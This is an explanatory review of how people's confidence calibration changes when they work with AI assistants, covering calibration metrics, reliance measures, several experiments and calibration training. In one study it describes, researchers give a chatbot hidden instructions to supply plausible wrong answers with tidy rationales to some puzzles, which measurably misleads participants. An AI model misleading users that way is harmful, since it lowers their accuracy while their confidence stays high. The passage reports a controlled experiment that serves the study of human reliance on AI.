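# Which Debiasing Techniques Keep People Calibrated When They Work with AI Assistants

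## What calibration means when an AI helps with the judgment

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a doctor gives 80% confidence to each of fifty diagnoses and forty prove correct, she is well calibrated. If only thirty prove correct, she is overconfident. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common fault as over-extremity, which means people give probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than their ability to tell the cases apart justifies.

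When an AI assistant supplies answers, advice or plans, the person states confidence in something she only partly worked out herself, and her accuracy depends on a system whose mistakes she may be unable to see. Psychologists and interface designers have several debiasing techniques, which are trainings, instructions or interface features meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment. Calibration training gives people practice and feedback on their confidence. Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why an answer might be wrong, and a premortem means assuming that a plan has already failed and explaining why. Cognitive forcing functions make people do some thinking before they can see or accept the AI's answer. Designers can also display how reliable the AI is. Whether any of these techniques keeps people calibrated depends on what one measures, and researchers measure quite different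 things under similar names.

### The measures

The simplest measure of calibration subtracts average accuracy from average confidence. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. But errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose someone is 100% confident in fifty answers and 60% confident in another fifty, and gets forty right in each group. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 80%, so the difference is zero, even though her confidence was 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second.

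Expected calibration error (ECE) removes the cancelling. The researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. The person above has an ECE of 0.20. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) and *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both used this formula in experiments where people guessed, with an AI's help, whether a stranger earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The choice of bins affects the result somewhat, and estimates from few answers are noisy, so ECE figures from different studies can be compared only roughly. ECE also doesn't show whether a person is overconfident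 or underconfident, so the simple difference is needed too.

A person can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero without knowing which of her answers are wrong. If she knows that she gets 80% of a certain kind of question right, she can report 80% confidence every time. Her confidence then lacks resolution, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

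The Brier score covers both properties at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. People cannot improve their expected score by shading their confidence up or down. If an answer has a chance a of being right and the person states p, her expected penalty is a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p², which rearranges to (p − a)² + a(1 − a). Only the first part depends on what she says, and it vanishes only when p equals a.

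The same rearrangement splits the score into three parts, a result that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to Murphy in 1973. Group the answers by the confidence stated. Let wₖ be the share of answers in group k, pₖ the confidence stated there, aₖ the fraction right in that group, and ā the fraction right overall. Averaging the penalty over groups gives Σ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² + Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ), and the second sum equals ā(1 − ā) − Σ wₖ(aₖ − ā)². So:

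Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Most papers call the calibration error "reliability", even though a lower value means better calibration. Outcome uncertainty is the penalty that comes only from the mix of right and wrong answers. The split is exact when everyone in a group states the same number, and approximate when the group combines nearby numbers.

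### One hundred answers

Three people each answer 100 questions with an AI's help, and each gets 80 right. Ann reports 90% confidence in every answer, and Ben reports 80%. Carla reports 95% confidence in 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% in the other 40, of which 23 are right.

Each of Ann's 80 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total, and each of her 20 wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 17, or 0.17 per answer. The same calculation gives 0.16 for Ben and about 0.126 for Carla. Outcome uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three.

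| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 90% on everything | 0.010 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.10 |
| Ben: 80% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Carla: 95% on 60, 57.5% on 40 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.126 | 0 |

Ann's score is worse than the outcome uncertainty, so she would have done better to quote her overall hit rate every time. Ben does that. He and Carla are equally well calibrated, but only Carla's confidence shows which answers to check. If she has time to check 40 answers, she can choose the 40 she was unsure of and find 17 of her 20 mistakes. Ben has to pick 40 at random and will find about 8. On Li and Steyvers's measure, counting ties as half, Carla scores about 0.78 and Ben 0.5.

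Suppose a technique takes ten points off everybody's confidence and changes no answers. Ann drops to 80% and becomes perfectly calibrated. Ben drops to 70%, his ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, and his Brier score rises to 0.17, which was Ann's score before the change. In a group made up half of Anns and half of Bens, average ECE would be 0.05 both before and after, and a researcher might conclude that nothing had happened. A report that an exercise "reduced confidence" is therefore no evidence about calibration unless we also know how people's confidence compared with their accuracy beforehand. Carla, whose confidence drops to 85% and 47.5%, also becomes less well calibrated, but her Brier score of 0.136 is still better than Ben's before or after the change, because her resolution has not changed.

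Poor resolution is harder to repair than poor calibration. Li and Steyvers note that engineers can often correct an AI model's calibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence, while improving its sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training. Likewise, anyone who knows Ann's record can subtract ten points from each of her estimates, but no rescaling can separate Ben's eighties into two groups like Carla's.

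Calibration and resolution together do not determine how useful someone's confidence is. Hegeman and colleagues work through an example with two perfectly calibrated systems for spotting cancerous cells. System A gives a probability of 0 to a sixth of the cases, 50% to two thirds and 100% to the last sixth. System B gives about 21% to half the cases and about 79% to the rest. Both have a resolution of 1/12. A clinician who intervenes whenever the probability exceeds 25% does better with A (an expected value of 0.292 against 0.269), and one who intervenes only above 50% does better with B (0.144 against 0.083). The sensible threshold depends on how bad a needless intervention is compared with a missed cancer, which calibration scores do not measure.

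The Brier score can also mislead in comparisons of people with and without an AI. Suppose Dan gets 60% right alone and says 60%, for a Brier score of 0.24. With the AI he gets 80% right and says 95%. His score improves to 0.18, even though he has gone from perfect calibration to 15 points of overconfidence. This happens because his higher accuracy reduced the outcome uncertainty by more than his overconfidence added to the score. The problem doesn't arise when people state the probability of an outside event whose frequency the experimenter holds fixed. Hegeman and colleagues, for example, asked for the probability that a cell was cancerous and made half the cells cancerous. Studies without a fixed frequency need to report the components of the score separately.

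### Whose answer is the confidence about?

Someone working with an AI makes several judgments, each of which can be miscalibrated. Self-confidence is her confidence in her own answer before she sees the AI's. She also judges how likely the AI's answer is to be right. After weighing both, she settles on a final answer, and her confidence in it is her joint confidence. After a set of questions, she may also estimate her overall score, such as "I got about 90 of those right".

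*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, a 2025 study, measured people's confidence in themselves separately from their confidence in the generative AI. Accuracy rose with self-confidence but had no detectable relation to confidence in the AI. Advice made people more accurate without disturbing the link between their accuracy and their self-confidence. If the study had measured only confidence in the AI, people would have seemed to have no idea how well they were doing.

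A person's confidence in an AI's answer is also distinct from the confidence the AI displays. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. After reading a model's standard explanations, people estimated its chance of being right with a much higher ECE than the model's internal confidence had. On multiple-choice questions, the main cause was that people believed the models too readily. People can also be better calibrated about an AI than the AI is about itself. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants had only an AI's stated confidence to go on, and over repeated trials they learned to predict whether the AI was right, even when the experimenters reversed the signal so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

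The overall estimate matters because people use it to decide whether they need help at all. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a 2026 paper on self-assessment with AI, cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their competence tended to turn down AI advice they should have taken. Asking people whether their confidence is appropriate is not a very good way to measure calibration. When Ma and colleagues asked this after a task without AI, the group that had received no calibration help had the worst ECE, yet it rated its confidence as more appropriate than two of the groups that had received help did.

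Some studies measure confidence on a rating scale, which cannot show calibration because a rating is not a probability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports confidence ratings before the AI's prediction, after it, and after an explanation of it. Accuracy rose after the prediction, while confidence barely changed (3.66, then 3.61). The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81, but accuracy stayed at 48.8%. These results show that confidence and accuracy changed separately, but not whether 3.81 is too high for someone who is right about half the time.

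### Reliance is a different outcome

Most experiments on AI assistance ask whether people take the AI's advice when they should. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Ma and colleagues compute them like this:

Overreliance = wrong final answers when the AI was wrong / all cases where the AI was wrong

Underreliance = wrong final answers when the AI was right / all cases where the AI was right

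Neither formula includes anyone's confidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen measured decision accuracy, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance. Eight collected confidence ratings, which the review groups with trust and perceived usefulness as supplementary subjective measures. Reliance studies are good evidence on who accepts bad advice, but they usually don't show whether people know how likely they are to be right.

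Overreliance can fall while calibration gets worse. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Eve accepts every answer and gives each one 80% confidence. She follows all 20 wrong answers, so her overreliance is 100%, but her calibration is perfect. Then her employer makes her write down her own answer before she sees the AI's. She now rejects 10 of the AI's 20 wrong answers and, by mistake, 10 of its 80 right ones, so she still gets 80 right. The extra work makes her more confident, and she now gives each of her answers 95%. Her overreliance has halved, which researchers who measured only overreliance would call a success, but her underreliance has risen from 0 to 12.5% and her ECE from 0 to 0.15.

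A pattern like Eve's appeared in Li and colleagues' experiment. Among the 90 people who used the AI as an advisor, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence showed less overreliance (a correlation of −0.23) but more underreliance (0.34), and their final decisions were slightly less accurate (−0.22). Li and colleagues' explanation is that most of these people had become more confident without becoming more accurate, so they kept their own answers whether the advice was good or bad.

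Ma and colleagues found a different pattern in 94 people doing the same kind of task. Worse calibration correlated with both more underreliance (0.40) and more overreliance (0.34). The studies probably disagree partly because they define overreliance differently. Ma and colleagues' formula counts people as overreliant when they agree with a wrong AI, even if they would have been wrong anyway. Weak performers therefore score badly on reliance, and at any given level of confidence they also tend to have a larger calibration gap. Li and colleagues counted only people who began with the right answer and gave it up. Their definition seems cleaner for this purpose, though the correlations in both studies are modest and do not establish causation. Both studies also measured the calibration of people's first answers, before the AI's advice, and not the calibration of joint confidence.

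### Three tests for a technique

Considering the opposite and the premortem can be worth trying without an AI, so a reasonable first test of such techniques is whether they improve calibration when people work alone. Passing that test does not guarantee that a technique will help when people work with an AI, because the AI changes how confident they should be. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants were right about 64% of the time alone, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If someone has learned to report 64% confidence when working alone, and still reports 64% after the AI raises her accuracy to 80%, she is underconfident by 16 points.

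So the technique also has to work while the AI is in use. Ma and colleagues compared three techniques on people working alone, then tested one of them, feedback on confidence, with 117 people using an AI. The feedback lowered ECE both times. In the second experiment it also reduced underreliance, but it had no significant effect on overreliance. Both experiments calculated ECE from people's own confidence, which in the second they gave before seeing the AI's suggestion. The result is therefore good evidence about self-confidence with an AI in the workflow, but weaker evidence about joint confidence, which is what a patient or client would want to know about.

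The third test is whether the improvement carries over to different tasks or to work after the AI is gone. Taking the AI away can undo good calibration. A person who rightly says 80% with the AI, and keeps saying it when she is back to 64% alone, is 16 points overconfident. Hegeman and colleagues tested novices who had watched an AI give cautious probabilities about blood cells. The novices then judged new cells without the AI, and their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution improved no more than that of the comparison groups, so they resembled Ann after her ten-point cut more than they resembled Carla. This was the same task in the same session, and Hegeman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other tasks.

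Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched the wider literature on reducing cognitive biases and found 52 studies to screen. Only 12 had adequately checked whether the benefit lasted at least 14 days, and only one had checked whether it carried over to different tasks and contexts.

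## How an AI assistant shifts a person's confidence

People usually become more confident when they work with an AI assistant, and they often become more accurate too. A debiasing technique therefore has to correct only the difference between the change in confidence and the change in accuracy. Confidence can rise by more than accuracy or by less.

### Twenty problems from a law-school test

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people twenty logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open beside each problem, and people had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence after every answer and, at the end, estimated how many of the twenty they had got right.

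Participants using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. This first study had no group working without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems unaided in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. That group averaged 9.45, which suggests that ChatGPT raised scores by about three and a half problems. ChatGPT alone did slightly better than the people using it, averaging 13.65 over 100 runs. In a statistical model of both groups, the upward bias in people's self-assessments was 0.45 with AI and 0.23 without, on the model's own scale, so it looked about twice as large with AI.

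That is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the extra overestimation, because the two groups came from separate studies and could have differed in other ways. Study 2 used 452 people and its own comparison group, and promised everyone extra pay for an accurate estimate:

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems right, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Own estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
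| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |

In Study 2, people with AI no longer overestimated their scores measurably more than people without it. The model's bias figures were 0.63 with AI and 0.75 without, too close to tell apart. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the studies to the lower precision of a smaller sample. But the figure for people without AI had more than tripled between the studies, while the figure for people with AI had risen by less than half. The doubling of the overestimate in Study 1 was therefore probably due at least as much to a comparison group that overestimated unusually little as to ChatGPT. Study 2 supports the conclusion that people overestimate their scores on this test by about four problems, and that ChatGPT raises the scores without reducing the overestimate.

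The AI looks better when people rate their confidence in single answers. In Study 2, people with ChatGPT averaged 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. People without it averaged 78 and 73. The slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so these ratings are not quite probabilities. Read as percentages, they give an average confidence of about 85% for people with ChatGPT, who were right 67% of the time, and about 75% for people without it, who were right 49% of the time. Overconfidence was therefore 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without it, because accuracy was 18 points higher with ChatGPT and confidence only 10 points higher. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly in both groups, with a resolution of 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it, where 0.5 means no separation.

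Without AI, low scorers tend to misjudge themselves more than high scorers do, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. When people used ChatGPT, the analysis showed no clear sign of this pattern in either study, only a tendency to overestimate themselves that all participants shared.

The result that attracted the most attention concerns AI literacy. "Higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", says Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly did overestimate their scores more; they gave higher estimates but did not score higher. But the correlation is small (0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2) and accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Since literacy was self-rated, people who generally overrate themselves would contribute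 to the correlation even if knowing about AI had no effect on confidence. It seems safe to conclude that a course on how language models work is no substitute for a technique aimed at calibration.

### An AI that is wrong half the time

ChatGPT was better than most people at the law-school problems, so their extra confidence had some basis. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, removed most of that basis by making the chatbot unreliable. They gave 359 people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Two thirds of the participants, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot. It had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale.

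People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, an average of about 51%. Access to the chatbot therefore raised accuracy by about 5 points but confidence by nearly 12, from 65.3% to 77.0%, so overconfidence grew from about 20 points to about 26.

Confidence rose by 12 points, about as much as in the law-school experiment (10 points), but accuracy rose by only 5 points, compared with 18. The comparison is rough because Shaw and Nave asked for one overall confidence rating in this experiment, while Fernandes and colleagues asked for a rating after every answer. Still, it looks as if having an AI at hand raises people's confidence by a fairly standard amount, and whether that is too much depends on how good the AI is. Within the chatbot group, people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not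 detectably less confident.

In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave collected confidence ratings for each puzzle. People were about equally confident whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong, although their accuracy was 74.4% when it was right and 37.7% when it was wrong. Confidence was still somewhat informative, as a ten-point increase went with 22% higher odds of being right. Some participants also received immediate feedback and a payment for each right answer. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers about twice as often as the other participants (42.3% against 20.0%), and their accuracy on puzzles with the chatbot available was 63%, against 50%. Their confidence hardly differed from the others', so they must have been less overconfident because they got more answers right.

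### When people adopt the AI's number

Unlike either chatbot, the AI in Li and colleagues' income-guessing experiment routinely displayed a probability, so the experiment could test whether people's confidence moves toward a particular number. Each of the 270 participants judged 120 strangers in three stages of 40: alone, then with the AI, then alone again. They used a slider to give both their answer and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%. In the middle stage, the AI's confidence averaged 80.4%, which matched its accuracy but was well above the 64% that people managed alone.

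The AI advised one group of people. In a second group, the person and the AI were equal partners, and whichever was more confident decided the answer. A third group only watched the AI decide. Half the people in each group learned after every question whether they had been right.

During the middle stage, people's average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's 80.4%, with the distance 0.42 standard deviations smaller than in the first stage. In the last stage, without the AI, the distance was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in the first. The AI's role made no detectable difference, so watching the AI was apparently enough to shift people's confidence. Their accuracy did not change over the three stages, so getting better at the task does not explain their growing confidence.

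The shift occurred even though participants recorded their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. If the AI gave 90% on question 12, that number could not affect what participants had already reported for that question, only their general level of confidence from question 13 onward. Asking people to commit to an answer and a confidence level first is a common way to protect their judgment from an AI's influence. It may protect the individual answer, but in this experiment it did not prevent the AI from shifting people's general confidence.

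Whether the shift did harm depended on where a person started. Take three people who are each right 64% of the time:

- One reports 72% confidence and moves up to 77%. She was 8 points overconfident and is now 13. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were in her position, overconfident but less confident than the AI.
- One reports 90% and comes down to 85%. His overconfidence falls from 26 points to 21. Twenty-five participants were more confident than the AI and too confident.
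- One reports 56% and moves up to 62%. She was 8 points underconfident and is now only 2, but if she carries on to 75% she will be worse off than when she began. Forty-four participants were underconfident.

Among the 201 people, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a higher expected calibration error (a correlation of −0.80 between distance and error, holding accuracy constant). The correlation is this strong largely because of arithmetic. A person whose confidence lies between her own accuracy and the AI's confidence can only move toward the AI by moving away from her accuracy. The AI's 80% confidence was about right for the AI but too high for people who were right 64% of the time. With a less confident AI, more people would have started above its confidence and lowered their own, which is why some designers make an AI's probabilities deliberately conservative.

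Feedback reduced how far people's confidence moved toward the AI's. People who received no feedback moved by 0.53 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.41 remained in the last stage. People who learned whether each answer was right moved by 0.32, and the 0.18 that remained in the last stage was too small to distinguish from chance. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to people learning from feedback how often they are right, which gives them something other than the AI's confidence to go by. Calibration training relies on the same kind of information.

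The 90 people who used the AI as an adviser also reported joint confidence in their final answers. Their joint confidence differed from the AI's confidence by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 7.9 points for their self-confidence. A joint confidence near 80% was probably about right for most of them, because their final answers agreed with the AI in 88% of cases and the AI was right 80% of the time. The problem is that the AI's confidence also seems to affect their confidence in the answers they reach alone.

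The experiment's main weakness is that no group answered all 120 questions without the AI. Practice alone might make people more confident, and because most participants began with confidence below 80%, any general rise would look like movement toward the AI. Li and colleagues reply that some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident. This is some evidence of the AI's influence, but people who give unusually high figures once tend to give less extreme ones the next time anyway. The timing is better evidence, because the distance between people's confidence and the AI's dropped in the stage in which the AI appeared.

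A randomised experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* found no such persistence. Three hundred people planned four events each, and about half of them received GPT-4's advice on the second and third. On the fourth event, which they planned without advice, these people were no more confident in themselves than those who had never received any. There is only weak evidence that advice raised self-confidence even while people had it. The groups did not differ overall, and the paper's claim that it did is based on a somewhat weaker link between confidence before and after planning among people who had advice (0.68 against 0.79). They saw two pieces of written advice, whereas Li and colleagues' participants saw forty stated probabilities. A lasting shift may require that sort of repetition, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to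 be sure.

### Help that leaves people underconfident

In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) examined how handing different parts of a task to AI affects people's confidence. Participants made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of help in remembering information and in judging it. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who had no help. Help with judgment made people overconfident, while help with both memory and judgment made them underconfident.

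The underconfidence is surprising. The paper's title suggests that these people's accuracy improved but their confidence did not rise as much. Perhaps people who hand over nearly everything no longer regard the answer as their own and give themselves little credit for it, though this is a guess. A technique that lowers confidence would make such people worse calibrated. If they also distrust the answers enough to reject good ones, they will lose accuracy as well.

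Cheatle and Banks found that unaided people were the best calibrated, but in the law-school experiment, people with and without ChatGPT overestimated their scores equally. The tasks may explain the difference, because unaided people were so overconfident about the law-school problems that they had little calibration to lose by using an AI.

### Three mechanisms, and a simpler one

Li and colleagues favour imitation as the explanation. People in groups tend to converge on one another's level of confidence, and earlier research suggests that this is partly unintentional. They might do the same with an AI that states its confidence. Consistent with this, people's confidence moved toward the AI's, and watching the AI was enough to move it. But Li and colleagues never varied the AI's average confidence. A direct test would give one group an AI that averages 65% confidence and another an equally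 accurate AI that averages 90%, then check whether the two groups' confidence diverges. Hegeman and colleagues' cautious AI, which left novices better calibrated when they later worked alone, comes closer to such a test. Imitating a stated confidence level also can't explain the extra confidence of people who used a chatbot that didn't state one.

People may also lose the cues that come from doing the work. Someone who solves a problem herself notices how long it took, where she hesitated and whether a second method gave the same answer, but she misses all of this if she pastes the problem into a chatbot. According to Aalto University's account of the law-school study, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question and so may have lacked the cues they needed. (Study 1 produced 11,944 prompts, or about 2.4 per question, so a minority must have prompted a great deal.) The study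 did not test this explanation, because it did not vary how much work people did themselves. The results for resolution also count somewhat against the explanation. People who have lost the cues to their own mistakes should be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but people with ChatGPT were no worse at this than people without it.

The best test of lost cues comes from research on outside help in general. In the eight experiments of *Harder Than You Think*, with 2,440 participants, people were better calibrated when help arrived after a delay or when they had to choose to take it. A delay presumably gives them time to find out whether they know the answer, and having to ask for help reminds them that they needed it. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) provides related evidence on how well people remember whether an idea was theirs or the AI's. Their confidence in that memory was a good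 guide to its accuracy when they had worked without AI, but a poor one when either they or the AI had elaborated the other's idea.

A chatbot's fluent explanation might also raise confidence because readers take the ease of following it as a sign that the answer is right, or that they could have worked it out themselves. This would explain why Shaw and Nave's participants were as confident about the chatbot's wrong answers as about its right ones, since both came with a tidy rationale. It would also fit the finding in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that an explanation raised people's confidence without changing their accuracy. But none of these experiments compared fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer, so they don't isolate the effect of fluency.

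A simpler explanation, which gets too little attention, is that people think the AI is better than it is. Before they saw any problems, Fernandes and colleagues' participants in Study 1 expected to get 15.96 out of 20 right with ChatGPT's help. Afterwards they thought they had got 16.50. They also thought that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7, about four more than it did. Most of the overestimate was therefore present before they had skipped any work or read a fluent answer. Lost cues or fluency may explain why working through twenty problems did not correct it.

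These explanations favour different remedies. If people copy the AI's number, a designer can change or hide it, and a user can keep track of how often she is right. If people lack cues, they should do some of the work before they see the AI's answer. If they think they understand more than they do, they should deliberately look for reasons the answer might be wrong. If they overrate the AI, they should see its track record on the task at hand.

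### Noticing the shift in one's own work

People need a written record to find this error. Asking themselves how confident they feel won't reveal it, because that feeling is what has shifted. For each question whose answer can be checked later, a person can write down their answer and confidence before using the AI, record their final answer and confidence afterwards, and add the outcome once it is known. They should make each entry at the time, because people are bad at remembering who contributed what to work they did with an AI.

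The record will show her things she could not have felt. If her self-confidence has risen over two months but her unaided answers are right no more often than before, her confidence has probably shifted as it did for Li and colleagues' participants. If her joint confidence is the same for wrong answers as for right ones, it has no resolution. She can also guess how many answers in each batch are right before she marks it. People using ChatGPT guessed 17 out of 20 when they had got 13 right, and a gap that large shows up quickly.

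Smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy take more answers to detect. With 20 answers and a true hit rate of 65%, the observed rate will often fall anywhere between about 45% and 85%. With 100 answers the range narrows to roughly 56% to 74%, which is enough to reveal overconfidence of 15 points but not of 5. Someone who always consults the AI will also need to answer some questions without it occasionally, because otherwise she can't tell whether her confidence in her own work still matches its accuracy.

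## Training calibration before the work begins

Calibration training uses questions with known answers, so people can find out in an afternoon how far off their confidence is. Records of real work build up more slowly, because the right answer to a diagnosis or a forecast may not be known for months. Psychologists showed in 1980 that the training works fairly well for people working alone. There is much less evidence on people working with an AI, and several of the relevant experiments measured something other than calibration.

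### How a session runs

The trainer starts with a few hundred questions that have definite answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, used sessions of 200 questions. A question might ask which of two cities has more people, or which of two historical events came first. The trainee picks an answer and writes down the probability that it is right. With two options, the scale runs from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty).

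After the last question, the trainer sorts the answers by stated probability and counts how many were right at each level. An invented trainee might get these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| 80% | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 90% | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| 100% | 40 | 34 | 85% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives her calibration curve. If she were perfectly calibrated, every point would fall on the diagonal. Her curve starts slightly above the diagonal and ends well below it.

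The trainer then goes through the curve with her. She averaged 75% confidence and got 67.5% right, so she was 7.5 points overconfident overall. Most of her error comes from the answers she felt sure about, and 6 of the 40 she called certain were wrong. Her guesses were slightly better than she thought, so she shouldn't lower her confidence across the board. In the next session, she should say about 75% when she feels 90% sure, and use 100% much less often. She answers 200 new questions and gets a new curve, which shows whether she has corrected too little or too much.

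### How many answers the feedback needs

A calibration curve needs more answers than an overall hit rate does, because it divides them among several levels of confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person gives 75% confidence to four answers. She will often get two or four right instead of three, and the gap between her confidence and her hit rate will average about 16 percentage points. With 20 answers at that level the average gap is about 8 points, and with 40 it is about 5. If a trainer gives her feedback from a curve with only four answers at each level, the trainer will be correcting gaps that are due to chance.

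A calibration curve with five points needs 100 answers to put 20 behind each point, and usually more, because people rarely spread their answers evenly across confidence levels. Hegeman and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, also say that trainers often need 100 or more answers to estimate one person's miscalibration. For someone who has time for only 50 questions, average confidence minus accuracy is a better measure than the curve.

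### What training does for people who work alone

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's first experiment, people gave 200 answers in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after each session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with only three sessions, so one long session with a good debriefing probably gives most of the benefit. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training, so they had little to gain on those.

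When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested their trainees on other tasks that called for probabilities, the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

The effect of the training did seem to last. In a follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 trainees between three months and a year after training and compared them with 12 untrained people and 8 experts. The experts were psychologists and assistants familiar with the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. Everyone answered the same 500 questions.

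| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The trainees' calibration error was about half that of either other group. During training they learned only how well calibrated they were, not the right answers to the questions, so they can't have improved by memorising facts. The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, and all of them overcorrected and became underconfident. This is a reason to doubt the value of general warnings that people trust AI too much, since they don't tell a person whether she does, or by how much.

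Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were not sure that their trainees had really become better calibrated. People in all three groups adjusted their confidence too little when questions became harder or easier, so each group was well calibrated only at one level of difficulty. For the untrained group this was a test on which they would get about 78% right, and for the trainees it was one on which they would get about 63% right. The follow-up happened to be close to the trainees' level, and also close to the difficulty of their training. To measure the problem, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into an easy half and a hard half and calculated:

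Sensitivity to difficulty = (confidence on easy − confidence on hard) / (accuracy on easy − accuracy on hard)

The ideal score is 1, but the untrained group averaged 0.37, the trainees 0.30 and the experts 0.60. When a trainee's accuracy rose by 10 points, her confidence rose by only about 3 points.

An AI assistant also changes how difficult the questions are. A trained person might be 64% confident and 64% accurate on her own, then reach 80% accuracy with an AI. If she reacts as she would to easier questions, her confidence will rise by about 5 points, leaving her 11 points underconfident. Real users may not react that way, since their confidence seems to rise by about the same amount whether the AI helps them a lot or a little. Either way, a calibration curve made without the AI is a poor guide to how confident someone should be with it.

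### The kind of feedback matters

Researchers disagree about how hard calibration is to teach. Hegeman and colleagues call it notoriously difficult. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), Caplin, Deming and colleagues consider it a relatively strong candidate for training. They note that some programmes have improved it in less than an hour, citing a 2024 study by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice of an interactive training app. Both groups cite the 1980 experiments, which suggest that people learn calibration quickly but that the learning does not transfer well.

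Part of the disagreement comes from lumping together different kinds of feedback. Hegeman and colleagues cite Martin and Mandel (2025) and an older study by Baranski and Petrusic for the finding that two simple kinds of feedback don't improve calibration. One tells people whether each answer was right, and the other scores them with a rule such as the Brier score.

Hegeman and colleagues' own experiment suggests the same. Before seeing any AI output, participants judged 100 blood cells. They were told the correct answer after each one and saw a figure calculated from their Brier score after every 50. One group then saw the AI's verdicts without probabilities. That group's calibration error was 0.067 during the first 100 judgments and essentially the same in the final test.

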